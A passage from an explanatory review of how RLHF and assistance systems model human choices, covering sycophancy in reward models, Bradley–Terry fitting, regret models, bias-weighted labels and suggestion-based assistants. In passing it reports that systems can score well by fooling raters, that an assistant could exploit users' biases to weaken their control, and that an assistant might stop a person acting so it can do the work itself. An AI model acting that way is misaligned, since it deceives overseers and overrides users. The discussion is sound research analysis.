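To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers added a user's mistaken suggestion to factual questions and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, agreement rose on the questions where agreeing answers had the higher average score and fell on the others. These tests used reward models that were already trained, so they didn't examine whether raters' choices caused the higher scores for agreement. The evidence for that link is the theory and earlier findings that raters favour answers matching a user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness.

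One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the Great Wall example, a penalty of 0.41 would keep agreement at its original 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest penalty that does this also changes the trained model as little as possible. But the developer needs a reliable way to detect answers that endorse false beliefs, and so has to know about the bias in advance.

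### What the scores mean when the assumption is false

The Bradley–Terry model could reproduce the raters' choices in the Great Wall example exactly, but often an exact match isn't possible. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training then finds the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to the real choice probabilities. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the pairs in the data with each pair weighted by how often it appears.

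The result can therefore depend on which comparisons a developer collects. The tenant in the earlier example chose flat A over B, B over C and C over A, although A was the best and C the worst. Equal numbers of all three comparisons gave the flats almost equal scores. If the data instead contain ten times as many comparisons of A and C as of each other pair, the best fit puts C ahead of B by 0.9 and B ahead of A by 0.9. This reverses the tenant's true ranking, even though the tenant chose in the same way throughout.

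Pukdee and colleagues also give a condition under which the assumption holds. If the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt are statistically independent, some set of Bradley–Terry scores fits the choice probabilities exactly. A developer who creates preferred answers by editing rejected ones violates this condition, so the model may not fit.

More data doesn't remove the mismatch. In one simulation, Pukdee and colleagues violated the Bradley–Terry assumption without changing the best-fitting scores. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores came close to that best fit, but the predicted choice probabilities were still off by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points when the assumption held.

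A perfect fit can also be misleading. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers raters who fall back on a default, such as a liking for concise answers or familiar formats, when they aren't paying full attention. Suppose careful thought would put answer A ahead by 1, but the default adds 1.5 to B. Raters then choose B 62% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry model can fit their choices perfectly by scoring B 0.5 higher than A. The fit doesn't show that the raters would favor A on reflection.

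*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that when raters disagree, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by *Borda count*, given unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model. Under this voting rule, each voter gives an answer one point for every answer they rank below it. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A receives an average of 1.2 points and B receives 1.4, so B gets the higher score even though most raters prefer A to B. This may be a reasonable compromise, but a developer would be wrong to read the scores as one typical person's utilities.

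### Total reward or good decisions

A developer can try to improve the choice model by reconsidering what people compare. Early RLHF research used short clips of behaviour and assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) objected that people also care about where a clip begins and ends. In one example, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a wall and ends just before the crash, while the second shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

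They proposed that people compare clips by *regret*, the reward that the actions in a clip give up compared with the best possible actions. When chance plays no part,

regret = V(start) − (total reward in the clip + V(end))

where V is the most reward obtainable from that point on. The probability of choosing the first clip is σ(regret of the second − regret of the first).

Suppose a van is five steps from its destination and each step gives a reward of −1. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in the other it drives two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the older model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. But the first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret model predicts that people will choose the first 98% of the time.

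The total-reward model can also fail to identify what people want, however many comparisons they make. Adding 2 to the reward for every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the model predicts the same choices. But the van's reward per step is now 1 instead of -1, and its best plan may be to drive around forever. Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, the regret model always identifies a reward with the right set of best plans.

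They tested both models on 1,812 choices by 50 people who had first learned the rewards in a delivery game. The average negative log-likelihood was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for total reward, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. Because the researchers knew the true reward, they could also check the reward inferred with each model. Both models led to near-optimal driving when trained on all the data, but the regret model did so more often with only a few dozen choices. The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is easier on a small map than in most real tasks.

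Most RLHF for language models treats an entire answer as a single step, which largely removes the difference between these two choice models. The difference could matter more when people compare long conversations or an AI agent's work over many steps.

### Teaching people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people answer to fit the choice model, rather than changing the model to fit people. They first showed one group each clip's total reward and another group its regret, with about 40 people in each group. Each group's choices moved significantly towards the choice model based on the number it saw. Developers can't normally show people these numbers, because calculating them requires the reward function the developers are trying to learn.

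The next experiment trained two groups of ten people to calculate either total reward or regret for themselves, and both groups' choices again conformed to the model they were taught. Training in regret also improved the inferred reward. After training in total reward, the inferred reward led to near-optimal driving less often than it did for untrained people, even though the trained group's choices fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the problem of identifying rewards from totals.

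When trained people moved on to a new spaceship game, those who had learned to use total reward kept using it, but training in regret had no significant effect on choices. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired people out. Untrained people's choices were also already fairly close to what the regret model predicts, which left less room for training to bring them closer.

Changing the question was easier but had smaller effects. With nine people per group, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices significantly towards total reward, while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider the reward in the clip and where the van ended up, but choices shifted significantly only towards regret, which measures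 the quality of the decision rather than its outcome. A small change in wording can therefore change what a label means, sometimes in a way the developer didn't intend.

These methods aim to change how people express their wants without changing the wants themselves. The experiments can't show whether that works outside a game, because the researchers told everyone which rewards to pursue.

### What raters believe about the system

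A rater's choice can also depend on what they expect the system to do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver. A rater who believes the car drives perfectly will choose the short road, and training on that choice may cause an imperfect car to drive off the cliff.

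The regret model assumes that the best possible actions follow each clip. Dandekar and colleagues instead assume that the actions the rater expects from the trained system follow it. Each action is then valued by its *advantage*, or how much better it is than what the rater expects the system to do on average in that state. The rater adds up the advantages in each clip and compares the sums by the Boltzmann rule.

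The ideal beliefs are those that lead to the best system that training can produce from the available clips. Suppose a rater's belief about the value of one action in one state differs from the ideal by δ. Dandekar and colleagues prove that the trained system loses at most

δ / (1 − γ)

in total reward, where γ is the discount factor. With δ at 0.5 and γ at 0.9, the limit is 5. The theorem assumes that raters make no random errors and that the system learns a separate action for each state, so it doesn't directly cover neural networks.

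An experiment in a simulated grid with cliffs varied how often the system moved at random and how often the raters believed it did. When the system never moved at random, raters with correct beliefs produced an average return of 7.9, compared with 3.5 for raters who thought half its moves were random. When half its moves were random, raters with correct beliefs produced −7.4, compared with −8.5 for raters who thought it never moved at random. But when 10% of its moves were random, raters who thought it never moved at random did better than raters who knew the true rate, with a return of 3.1 compared with 1.5.

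To find out whether beliefs affect real choices, Dandekar and colleagues showed one group a video of a self-driving car driving well and another group a video of the car drifting across lanes and crashing. A control group saw neither video. Everyone then compared pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, but faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. Each group had 46 people after the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks and balanced the groups. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, the analysis included only answers given with extremely high confidence, and the control group did not differ significantly from either of the others.

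A rater who picks the slower clip may care more about safety than about saving time, or may doubt the car's abilities. If the choice model assumes perfect driving, it will treat the doubt as a preference for caution. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters how the current system behaves before they compare clips. This informs raters only if the examples represent the system fairly; otherwise it manipulates them.

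### How far to trust each label

A developer may also have reasons to trust some labels more than others. In the Linda problem, for example, people read that Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Most judge her more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A rater who avoids the mistake provides a more useful label than one who makes it, but ordinary RLHF gives both raters the same β.

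Horter and colleagues set β separately for each label. A language model acting as a judge reads the question and the answers, and estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. Then

β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

where logistic is the S-shaped function written σ above. The threshold θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k sets how sharply β falls around it. The first column below uses round numbers for illustration, and the second uses the settings from their main experiment.

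| D | β with k = 10, θ = 0.5 | β with k = 30, θ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | Below 0.000001 |

With the settings they used, the formula works almost like a switch that keeps or discards a label.

D has to describe the rater's choice, not just the question. In a test on a small set of questions, a reward model that used only the judge's view of the chosen answer led to sound answers 54.6% of the time. When β depended only on how likely the question was to provoke a bias, the figure was 9.4%, about the same as with a fixed β. A question-based β treats raters who fell for the Linda problem the same as those who didn't, so the reward model still favors the majority's answer.

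This also means that the formula is no longer a choice model in the usual sense, because the probabilities it gives to the two possible choices need not add up to 1. It is better understood as a rule for discounting labels than as a description of how people choose. Suppose the sound answer scores 2 higher than the biased one, and β is 0.95 if the rater picks the sound answer and 0.02 if the rater picks the biased one. The formula then gives a probability of 0.87 to picking the sound answer and 0.49 to picking the biased one, which add up to 1.36.

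### Scaling the score difference or the loss

Horter and colleagues describe β as a weight on each comparison, but in their training loss it multiplies the difference between the scores:

−log σ(β × (r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

Weighting the loss itself would instead give β × −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The two are easy to confuse, and they lead to different scores. Suppose three raters choose the biased answer and one chooses the sound one. With the illustrative values of β from above, the scores that minimise the total loss are:

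| Rule | β for biased labels | β for sound label | Lead of the sound answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed β | 1 | 1 | −1.1 |
| β multiplies the difference | 0.02 | 0.95 | 3.6 |
| β multiplies the loss | 0.02 | 0.95 | 2.8 |

Both rules reverse the majority's preference here. When there are two answers, the one whose labels have the larger total β always ranks higher, in this case by 0.95 to 0.06.

The rules differ far more when the judge distrusts every label on a question. If all four labels have a β of 0.02, weighting the loss gives a lead of −1.1, the same as with a fixed β, because only the relative weights matter. Multiplying the score difference by β gives a lead of −1.1/0.02, or −55, because raters who choose almost at random would split three to one only if the gap were enormous. Training would probably stop long before the scores moved that far, since labels with a low β change them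 very slowly. But a developer who expects a low β only to reduce a label's influence could end up with extreme scores from the least trusted data.

A single β for every label has no such effect, because it only rescales the scores.

### Results with simulated bias

The main test used CogBias, a dataset of about 29,000 questions covering 29 cognitive biases. With three biased labels for every sound one, a language model trained using a separate β for each label gave sound answers 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training and under 2% with a fixed β. With five biased labels for every sound one, it still gave sound answers 53.5% of the time. A second language model improved from 45.8% to 60.0% at the three-to-one ratio. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, hardly changed.

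Results were weaker on BRU, a set of 205 questions about eight biases. The method reached 49.2%, compared with 9–10% for a fixed β, but this was only 8.3 points better than the untrained model. With 21 test questions, that improvement was not statistically significant.

The labels were simulated, which made the task easier. Every pair contained one answer with a known bias and one without it, so a judge could find the right answer by identifying the biased one. Real answers differ in accuracy, tone, length and much else, and a real rater may choose the biased-looking answer for a good reason. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random values of β, but not with a reward model trained only on the judge's verdicts, so it is unclear how much the raters' labels helped.

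### When the judge shares the bias

The method depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. Across the bias types in CogBias, the rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) between the judge's accuracy and the improvement over a fixed β was 0.84. For the 21 types where the judge was more than 85% accurate, the share of sound answers increased by more than 80 percentage points. For the four where it was less than 55% accurate, the share increased by at most one point.

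Horter and colleagues are somewhat reassured that these ineffective judges did not make the results worse. But a fixed β had already reduced sound answers to under 2%, so the results could hardly have got worse. They also added random noise to the judge's estimates and found that correct adjustments to β remained larger on average than incorrect ones, even when accuracy fell to 57%. However, they did not retrain the models with these noisier values, and random noise is different from a judge that consistently makes the same mistake as the raters.

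Such a judge could do serious harm where most labels are sound. Suppose three raters choose the sound answer and one chooses the biased answer, but the judge makes the Linda mistake and classifies the three sound choices as biased. Each sound label then gets a β of 0.02, and the biased label gets 0.95. The biased answer then leads by 3.6, whereas with a fixed β the sound answer would lead by 1.1.

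Language models share many human biases. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) cites a study of moral decisions in which reframing a question shifted language models' responses by 45% and people's by 5%. A model acting as a judge may be biased even when it can check the evidence. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges confirmed that a database transfer had copied all 200 rows. One gave the transfer a score of 0.99. The other, which had also seen a false warning attributed to an expert, gave it 0.70 and failed it.

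Horter and colleagues have a partial solution. On CogBias, they used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases that the judge consistently got backwards, and reversed its estimates for those. This can correct a judge that shares a bias, as long as whoever labels the examples doesn't share it too, but it doesn't help when the judge is right only half the time.

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) presents a method that doesn't use a judge and learns how reliable each rater is while learning the rewards. This could identify raters who answer carelessly. But if most raters make the Linda mistake, the few who avoid it will disagree with the majority and may look unreliable.

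### The charge of paternalism

A developer who discounts people's choices because a language model labels them as biased may be imposing its own idea of what people should want. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that ignoring these biases also has a downside, because the trained model would pass them on to users, who may accept its answers with little questioning.

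The reply is convincing for the Linda problem, where the rules of probability determine the right answer and many raters would probably accept the correction. It is weaker for a tendency such as loss aversion, which experiments can demonstrate but which some people would endorse on reflection. The experiments also concern people in general, while the judge has to decide whether a particular rater made a mistake. The method never reverses a label, because β can't fall below zero, but a rater whose choices the judge rates as unreliable will have almost no influence on the reward model.

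*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) instead argues that developers who want to align language-model judges with people should correct the judges relative to human preferences, not in absolute terms. By that standard, a judge that disagrees with most raters may be the one that needs correcting.

Horter and colleagues' experiments can't settle this dispute, since simulated raters have no views of their own to overrule. Researchers could explain the suspected bias to real raters and ask whether they still stood by their choices. The answers might depend on the explanation, but developers would at least learn which corrections people reject.

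## Using a choice model to assist a user

Developers usually fit a reward model before releasing a system, but an assistant that works alongside one person can keep learning while it helps. It starts with beliefs about the person's utilities and biases, makes a suggestion or asks a question, and uses the response to update those beliefs before it acts again.

The choice model does two jobs in this loop. Let ω stand for the person's utilities, θ for their biases, and b(ω, θ) for the probability that the assistant currently gives to each combination. Before making a suggestion, the assistant predicts the response:

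P(response given suggestion) = Σ b(ω, θ) × P(response given suggestion, ω, θ)

Afterwards, it uses the same model as the likelihood in Bayes' rule to interpret the response and update b.

A mistake in the choice model therefore distorts both the assistant's prediction of how a user will respond and what it infers from the response. Suppose a travel assistant estimates a 50% chance that a user likes museums, and is considering whether to suggest one across town. Its choice model assumes that museum lovers accept such suggestions 80% of the time and other people 10%. It predicts a 45% chance of acceptance, and a refusal would lower its estimate that the user likes museums to 18%. But if half of all users accept distant suggestions only 10% of the time, whatever their tastes, the chance of acceptance is really 28%, and a refusal should lower the estimate only to 38%. After a refusal, the assistant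 may stop suggesting museums altogether, even nearby ones.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach to *assistance games*, in which a person and an assistant share the same reward but only the person knows at first what it is. The assistant does well only if the person gets what they want, so it has a reason to ask when it is unsure. In RLHF, a system can also score well by fooling the raters.

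### Advising a user with unknown biases

De Peuter and Kaski (2023), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, studied an assistant that has not interacted with the user before and has to infer both the user's utilities and biases during the task. Their example is an architect who knows how to design houses but has new clients and couldn't write down exactly what would make the new design good. The assistant only gives advice of the form "have you considered this?", and the user decides what to do.

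The user model has two steps. The user first picks an action by the Boltzmann rule, using action values Q̂ from their own view of the problem, which biases can distort. They then compare that action with the suggestion and switch with probability

P(switch) = σ(β₂ × (Q̂(suggestion) − Q̂(own choice)))

Comparing two actions is easier than searching through all of them, so β₂ can be higher than the β in the first step. In one task it was ten times as high. If β₂ is 10 and the suggestion is better by 0.2 in the user's view, the user switches to it 88% of the time, compared with 55% for a β of 1. Advice can therefore help people who are better at recognising a good action than at finding one.

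The assistant chooses its advice by simulating many possible futures. In each simulation, it draws one candidate user from its beliefs about the user and simulates that user's responses. The simulations assign a higher value to suggestions that different kinds of users would respond to differently, because those responses will improve later advice.

In the first task, simulated users planned a day trip from 100 sights, with hidden interests and a hidden tolerance for admission fees. About half never considered adding a sight more than 500 metres from their current route, a bias that De Peuter and Kaski call anchoring. They report in an appendix that, after two interactions, the assistant identified with 95% accuracy whether a user had this bias.

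One experiment compared advice with three systems that took over trip planning. The first watched the user for a while and then finished planning the trip itself, the second asked the user to compare pairs of trips before planning one, and the third did the planning but could hand individual steps back to the user. From 18 interactions onward, users who received advice had significantly better trips than users of any of these systems. An assistant that could both advise and edit the trip was ahead from eight interactions onward, partly because it could add distant sights that a biased user would have refused.

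In the second task, users decided how much of three products to make at each of 50 steps. They planned for a single level of demand, which was too high if they were optimistic and too low if they were pessimistic. These are the average rewards over 20 runs:

| Form of help | Reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Takes over after watching ten decisions | 165.6 |
| Takes over but can hand steps back | 163.1 |
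| Advises, assuming every user is pessimistic | 173.3 |
| Advises, assuming no user is biased | 175.5 |
| Advises, assuming every user is optimistic | 179.9 |
| Advises and infers the bias | 185.5 |
| Takes over, knowing the true reward | 187.6 |

Inferring the user's bias helped, but advice based on a wrong assumption about the bias still did better on average than inferring the bias and taking over the decision. This suggests that leaving the decision to the user mattered at least as much as modelling the bias correctly.

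De Peuter and Kaski attribute this to what happens when the assistant is wrong. Suppose the assistant estimates that a change has a 70% chance of improving a design by 1 and a 30% chance of making it worse by 4. If the assistant makes the change itself, the expected value is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5. If it suggests the change instead, and the user would accept it 90% of the time when it is good and 5% of the time when it is bad, the expected value is 0.63 − 0.06 = 0.57. An assistant that makes changes itself has to be more cautious because nobody will stop its mistakes.

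This protection depends on the user refusing bad advice. If a bias made the user in this example accept the bad change 60% of the time, the suggestion's expected value would fall to −0.09. De Peuter and Kaski also warn that an assistant with an accurate model of a user could exploit the user's biases to weaken the user's control. Their experiments did not test what happens when the assistant is wrong about how users decide, since the simulated users followed almost the same model that the assistant assumed. Planning the advice was also slow, taking about ten hours of processor time for each trip.

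### Good advice that leaves the user worse off

Users can do worse with advice than without it, even when they are free to refuse it. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows this with an example of a road that forks twice. Going left at the first fork gives a reward of 0.5. Going right leads to the second fork, where right gives 1 and left gives −1. An inexperienced user goes left at the first fork, but would choose at random at the second.

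The best plan is to go right twice. If the assistant suggests this and the user accepts each suggestion with probability α, the expected reward is

(1 − α) × 0.5 + α × [α × 1 + (1 − α) × 0] = (1 − α)/2 + α²

This is 0.69 when α is 0.75, but 0.44 when α is 0.25, which is less than the user would get alone. The advice leads the user to a place where they need more help but often ignore it. The assistant should suggest going left whenever α is below one half.

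Dieckow and Murena's assistant plans for what the user will probably do, including what they do when they ignore the advice. They prove that this never leaves the user worse off on average, provided the assistant knows both α and the user's own habits. Otherwise it has to estimate them from

P(action) = α × [1 if it was suggested, 0 if not] + (1 − α) × P(the user would do it anyway)

If α is 0.3 and the user would have taken the suggested action half the time anyway, they take it 65% of the time. An assistant that counted every match as acceptance would estimate its influence at more than twice the true value. In simulations, overestimating acceptance was the most damaging error.

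The simulated users walked across a grid towards a target while landmarks attracted or repelled them. When users accepted at most 30% of suggestions, the assistant that estimated their behaviour did significantly better than one that always suggested the best move. In another test, users became less willing to accept suggestions over time, and the assistant learned to save its advice for critical moments. But the assistant was given the users' goal from the start: only the target and the length of the walk mattered. A real tourist who stops at a landmark may want to see it, and an assistant that treats the stop as an error will advise them to move on.

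The right kind of help can also depend on why a user makes mistakes. Zhu and colleagues proposed an assistant for their simulated users with fading memories. It chooses whether to do nothing, hint at an action, or remind the user of something they saw earlier.

### Users who are still learning their own tastes

People often have to try things to find out what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this as a repeated choice. In each round the person asks for an option, the assistant decides which option they get, and the person finds out how good it is. The assistant sees the requests but never sees how good the options were.

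If people know their tastes and ask for their favourite most often, the assistant can provide whatever they have requested most. The expected total loss then stays finite, however long the process continues. The same rule can fail permanently if the person is still learning their tastes. Suppose a person would prefer coffee to tea, but their first cup of coffee was bad. They ask for tea, the assistant keeps providing it, and every request looks like more evidence that tea is their favourite. The person never has the second cup of coffee that might have changed their mind.

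An assistant that models the person's learning can occasionally order coffee. Chan and colleagues prove that this works if the person asks most often for the option that has been best on average so far. The assistant keeps trying every option, but less and less often, and otherwise follows the person's most common request. In the long run, it almost always provides the best option.

They also trained neural networks to assist simulated people who chose among four options for 50 rounds, where each round gave a reward of 0 or 1. The table shows how much the assistant changed the total reward:

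| How the person learns | Assistant models this correctly | Assistant assumes they know their tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an option after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Close to optimal | −0.71 | −1.50 |

An assistant that assumed people already knew their tastes did worse than no help for four of the five kinds of learner. The learner that switched after every failure learned poorly alone but gained the most from help, because each request revealed whether the last outcome was good. An assistant trained for the wrong kind of learner often did harm too, but the one trained for people who usually pick the best option so far helped all of the first four kinds. The simulated learners all followed simple rules,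 and nobody knows which of these rules, if any, describes a real user well enough.

### Refusing what is hard to evaluate

A user may refuse a suggestion because they don't want it or because they can't easily tell whether it is good. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, give the example of a sweeping rewrite of a program, which may be a real improvement but take too much effort to check. They model the probability of acceptance as

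P(accept) = σ(κ × [ΔV − ρ × g(d)])

ΔV is how much more the user values the proposed design than the current one. The distance between the two designs is d, and g converts it into the effort of evaluating the proposal. ρ sets how strongly that effort counts against a proposal for this user, and κ plays the role of β. When ρ is zero, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model for a choice between the two designs. Zhu and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that people refuse large changes by default, and depart from this default only as far as the gain in value justifies the mental effort.

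An assistant can't tell from a single refusal which of the two explanations is right. With κ = 1 and g(d) = d², suppose a user refuses a proposal at distance 2. They would accept it 12% of the time if it is worth nothing to them and ρ is 0.5, but also if it is an improvement of 2 and ρ is 1. A smaller proposal in the same direction might help. If half the change brings half the improvement, the user would accept it 38% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, so the assistant would still need several answers to tell the cases apart.

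Zhu and colleagues work out which proposals reveal most about ρ. In their example, a proposal at distance t is an improvement of t, the penalty is 0.5t² and κ is 1, so P(accept) = σ(t − 0.5t²). They measure how much an answer reveals by its *Fisher information*, which is high when a small change in ρ would noticeably change the probability of the answer:

I(t) = κ² × g(t)² × P(accept) × P(refuse)

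| Distance t | P(accept) | P(accept) if ρ were 0.6 | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 60% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 18% | 8% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.4% | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.06% | less than 0.01% | 0.3 |

The user is most likely to accept a suggestion at distance 1, but their answer there hardly depends on ρ. Beyond distance 2, they are more likely to refuse than accept. Their answer gives the most information about ρ near distance 3, where they accept only about 18% of the time. At greater distances it gives less, because they are almost certain to refuse. Zhu and colleagues prove that the most informative distance is always one where the user is more likely to refuse, provided the penalty eventually outgrows the improvement. An assistant that only makes suggestions it expects the user to accept will therefore learn slowly about what the user can evaluate.

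The penalty in the formula could reflect a limitation or a preference. A writer may refuse a heavily edited draft because checking it is too much work or because she wants the text to remain her own, and both reasons could produce the same ρ. Zhu and colleagues' assistant leaves the penalty out when it judges the final design, so it might lead the writer, through a series of small edits, to a text she would have refused if she had seen it all at once. This would help her if checking the edits was her only difficulty, but not if she wanted to keep her own words.

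### Planning two proposals ahead

Since a refusal can improve later proposals, the assistant has to weigh what it would learn against the cost of a wasted suggestion. Zhu and colleagues' planner imagines both answers to each possible proposal, updates its beliefs for each answer, and finds the best proposal to make next:

score = P(accept) × (expected value of the best next step after acceptance) + P(refuse) × (expected value of the best next step after refusal)

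They tested this on a task with two possible goals and only two proposals. The user values the preferred goal at 5 and the other at 4. Each goal has a halfway point, which is worth 1 for the preferred goal and −3 for the other. With ρ at 0.5 and κ at 1, users accept a direct proposal of the preferred goal 95% of the time and of the other goal 88% of the time, so their answer is weak evidence of which goal they prefer. But they accept the halfway point to the preferred goal 62% of the time and the halfway point to the other goal only 3% of the time.

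The planner always proposed a halfway point first and reached the preferred goal in 81.5% of 200 runs. A planner that looked only one step ahead reached it in 55.0%. Another, which looked two steps ahead but didn't account for how the first answer would change its beliefs, reached it in 55.5%. The average final value differed less, at 4.73 for the first planner and 4.54 for the last, because the wrong goal was nearly as good.

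The other task was a corridor that split into four branches, with the user's goal at the end of one of them. With ρ at 0.30, users would accept a direct jump from the start to the goal only 21% of the time, but a jump to the middle of the goal's branch 67% of the time. The new planner succeeded in 51.5% of runs, compared with 21.5% for the one-step planner, which kept proposing distant goals. When proposals were easier to evaluate (ρ = 0.18), the new planner had no advantage.

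In the corridor, however, the two-step planner that ignored how answers would change its beliefs did much better, succeeding in 76.5% of runs. Zhu and colleagues suggest that ordinary proposals already revealed enough there, making planning to learn partly redundant. That would explain equal results, but not a gap of 25 percentage points. The corridor results support looking ahead and accounting for the effort of evaluating proposals, while the evidence for planning to learn comes from the task with two goals, which they designed to require it. In both tasks, the users followed the assistant's own choice model. How best to measure distance in real work is also unknown, since a one-line change to a program can be harder to check than a new name in fifty places.

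### Tests with real people

All the users in these experiments were simulated, as were the designers and chemists in De Peuter's later study. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues tested a complete assistance loop with real people, who built houses in Minecraft. Only the person could see a blueprint of the house, so the assistant had to infer which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses was the goal from what the person built.

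Laidlaw and colleagues based their choice model partly on recordings of five people building houses. Two models that assumed people were close to optimal predicted real actions poorly, with an average negative log-likelihood above 6.5. A model that imitated people predicted their actions much better, at about 2, but built too slowly. The researchers therefore combined imitation with planning. The combined model predicted actions nearly as well as the imitation model and built at about the same speed as people.

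Participants needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The assistant placed blocks itself instead of suggesting them, but people could undo its work. When they broke one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the other wrong ones.

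In *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026), 114 people monitored readings from four drones for problems while an assistant gave spoken alerts. One version of the assistant shortened some alerts using a model of what each person already knew, which left time for other alerts. People who used this version detected more problems, and sooner, than those whose assistant described every problem in full. This supports planning around a model of the user, although the study modeled people's knowledge rather than what they wanted.

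The researchers assigned participants their goals in both experiments. This made success easy to measure, but it means that neither experiment tested whether an assistant can infer what people already want, or separate those wants from biases.

### When suggestions shape the choices

Over a longer period, an assistant's suggestions affect the choices it learns from. Part of this effect is easy to correct. Suppose a music assistant suggests 90 jazz tracks and ten folk tracks, and the user accepts 60% of each. If the assistant counts only the 54 jazz tracks and six folk tracks the user played, the user seems to strongly prefer jazz. A choice model that also accounts for what the assistant suggested shows no preference for either genre.

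This correction isn't enough if the suggestions change what the user wants. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that repeated choices may reflect an existing preference, earlier exposure or both, and that a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies. If 90 jazz tracks have given the user a taste for jazz, an assistant that assumes fixed utilities will infer that the user liked jazz all along. De Peuter and Kaski, Chan and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues all assume fixed utilities, although Chan and colleagues' users discover theirs gradually.

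A suggestion can also change the user's situation so that their later choices misrepresent what they want. In Zhu and colleagues' task with two goals, a user who has accepted the wrong goal is four steps from the right one. Moving there would bring an improvement of 1 but carry a penalty of 8 for the effort of evaluating the move, so the user would accept the correction less than one time in a thousand. An assistant that ignored this effort would take the refusals as evidence that the user was happy with the wrong goal.

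Some training methods can make this influence worse. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding an assistant only for its own correct actions, which made learning easier. But they warned that such an assistant might prevent the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

An assistant could sometimes make no suggestion and see what the user does. This is far less intrusive than the forced failures that can expose confirmation bias. It would show how much a suggestion changes the user's choice at that moment, but not what the user would have wanted without the earlier suggestions, which may already have influenced their unprompted choices.
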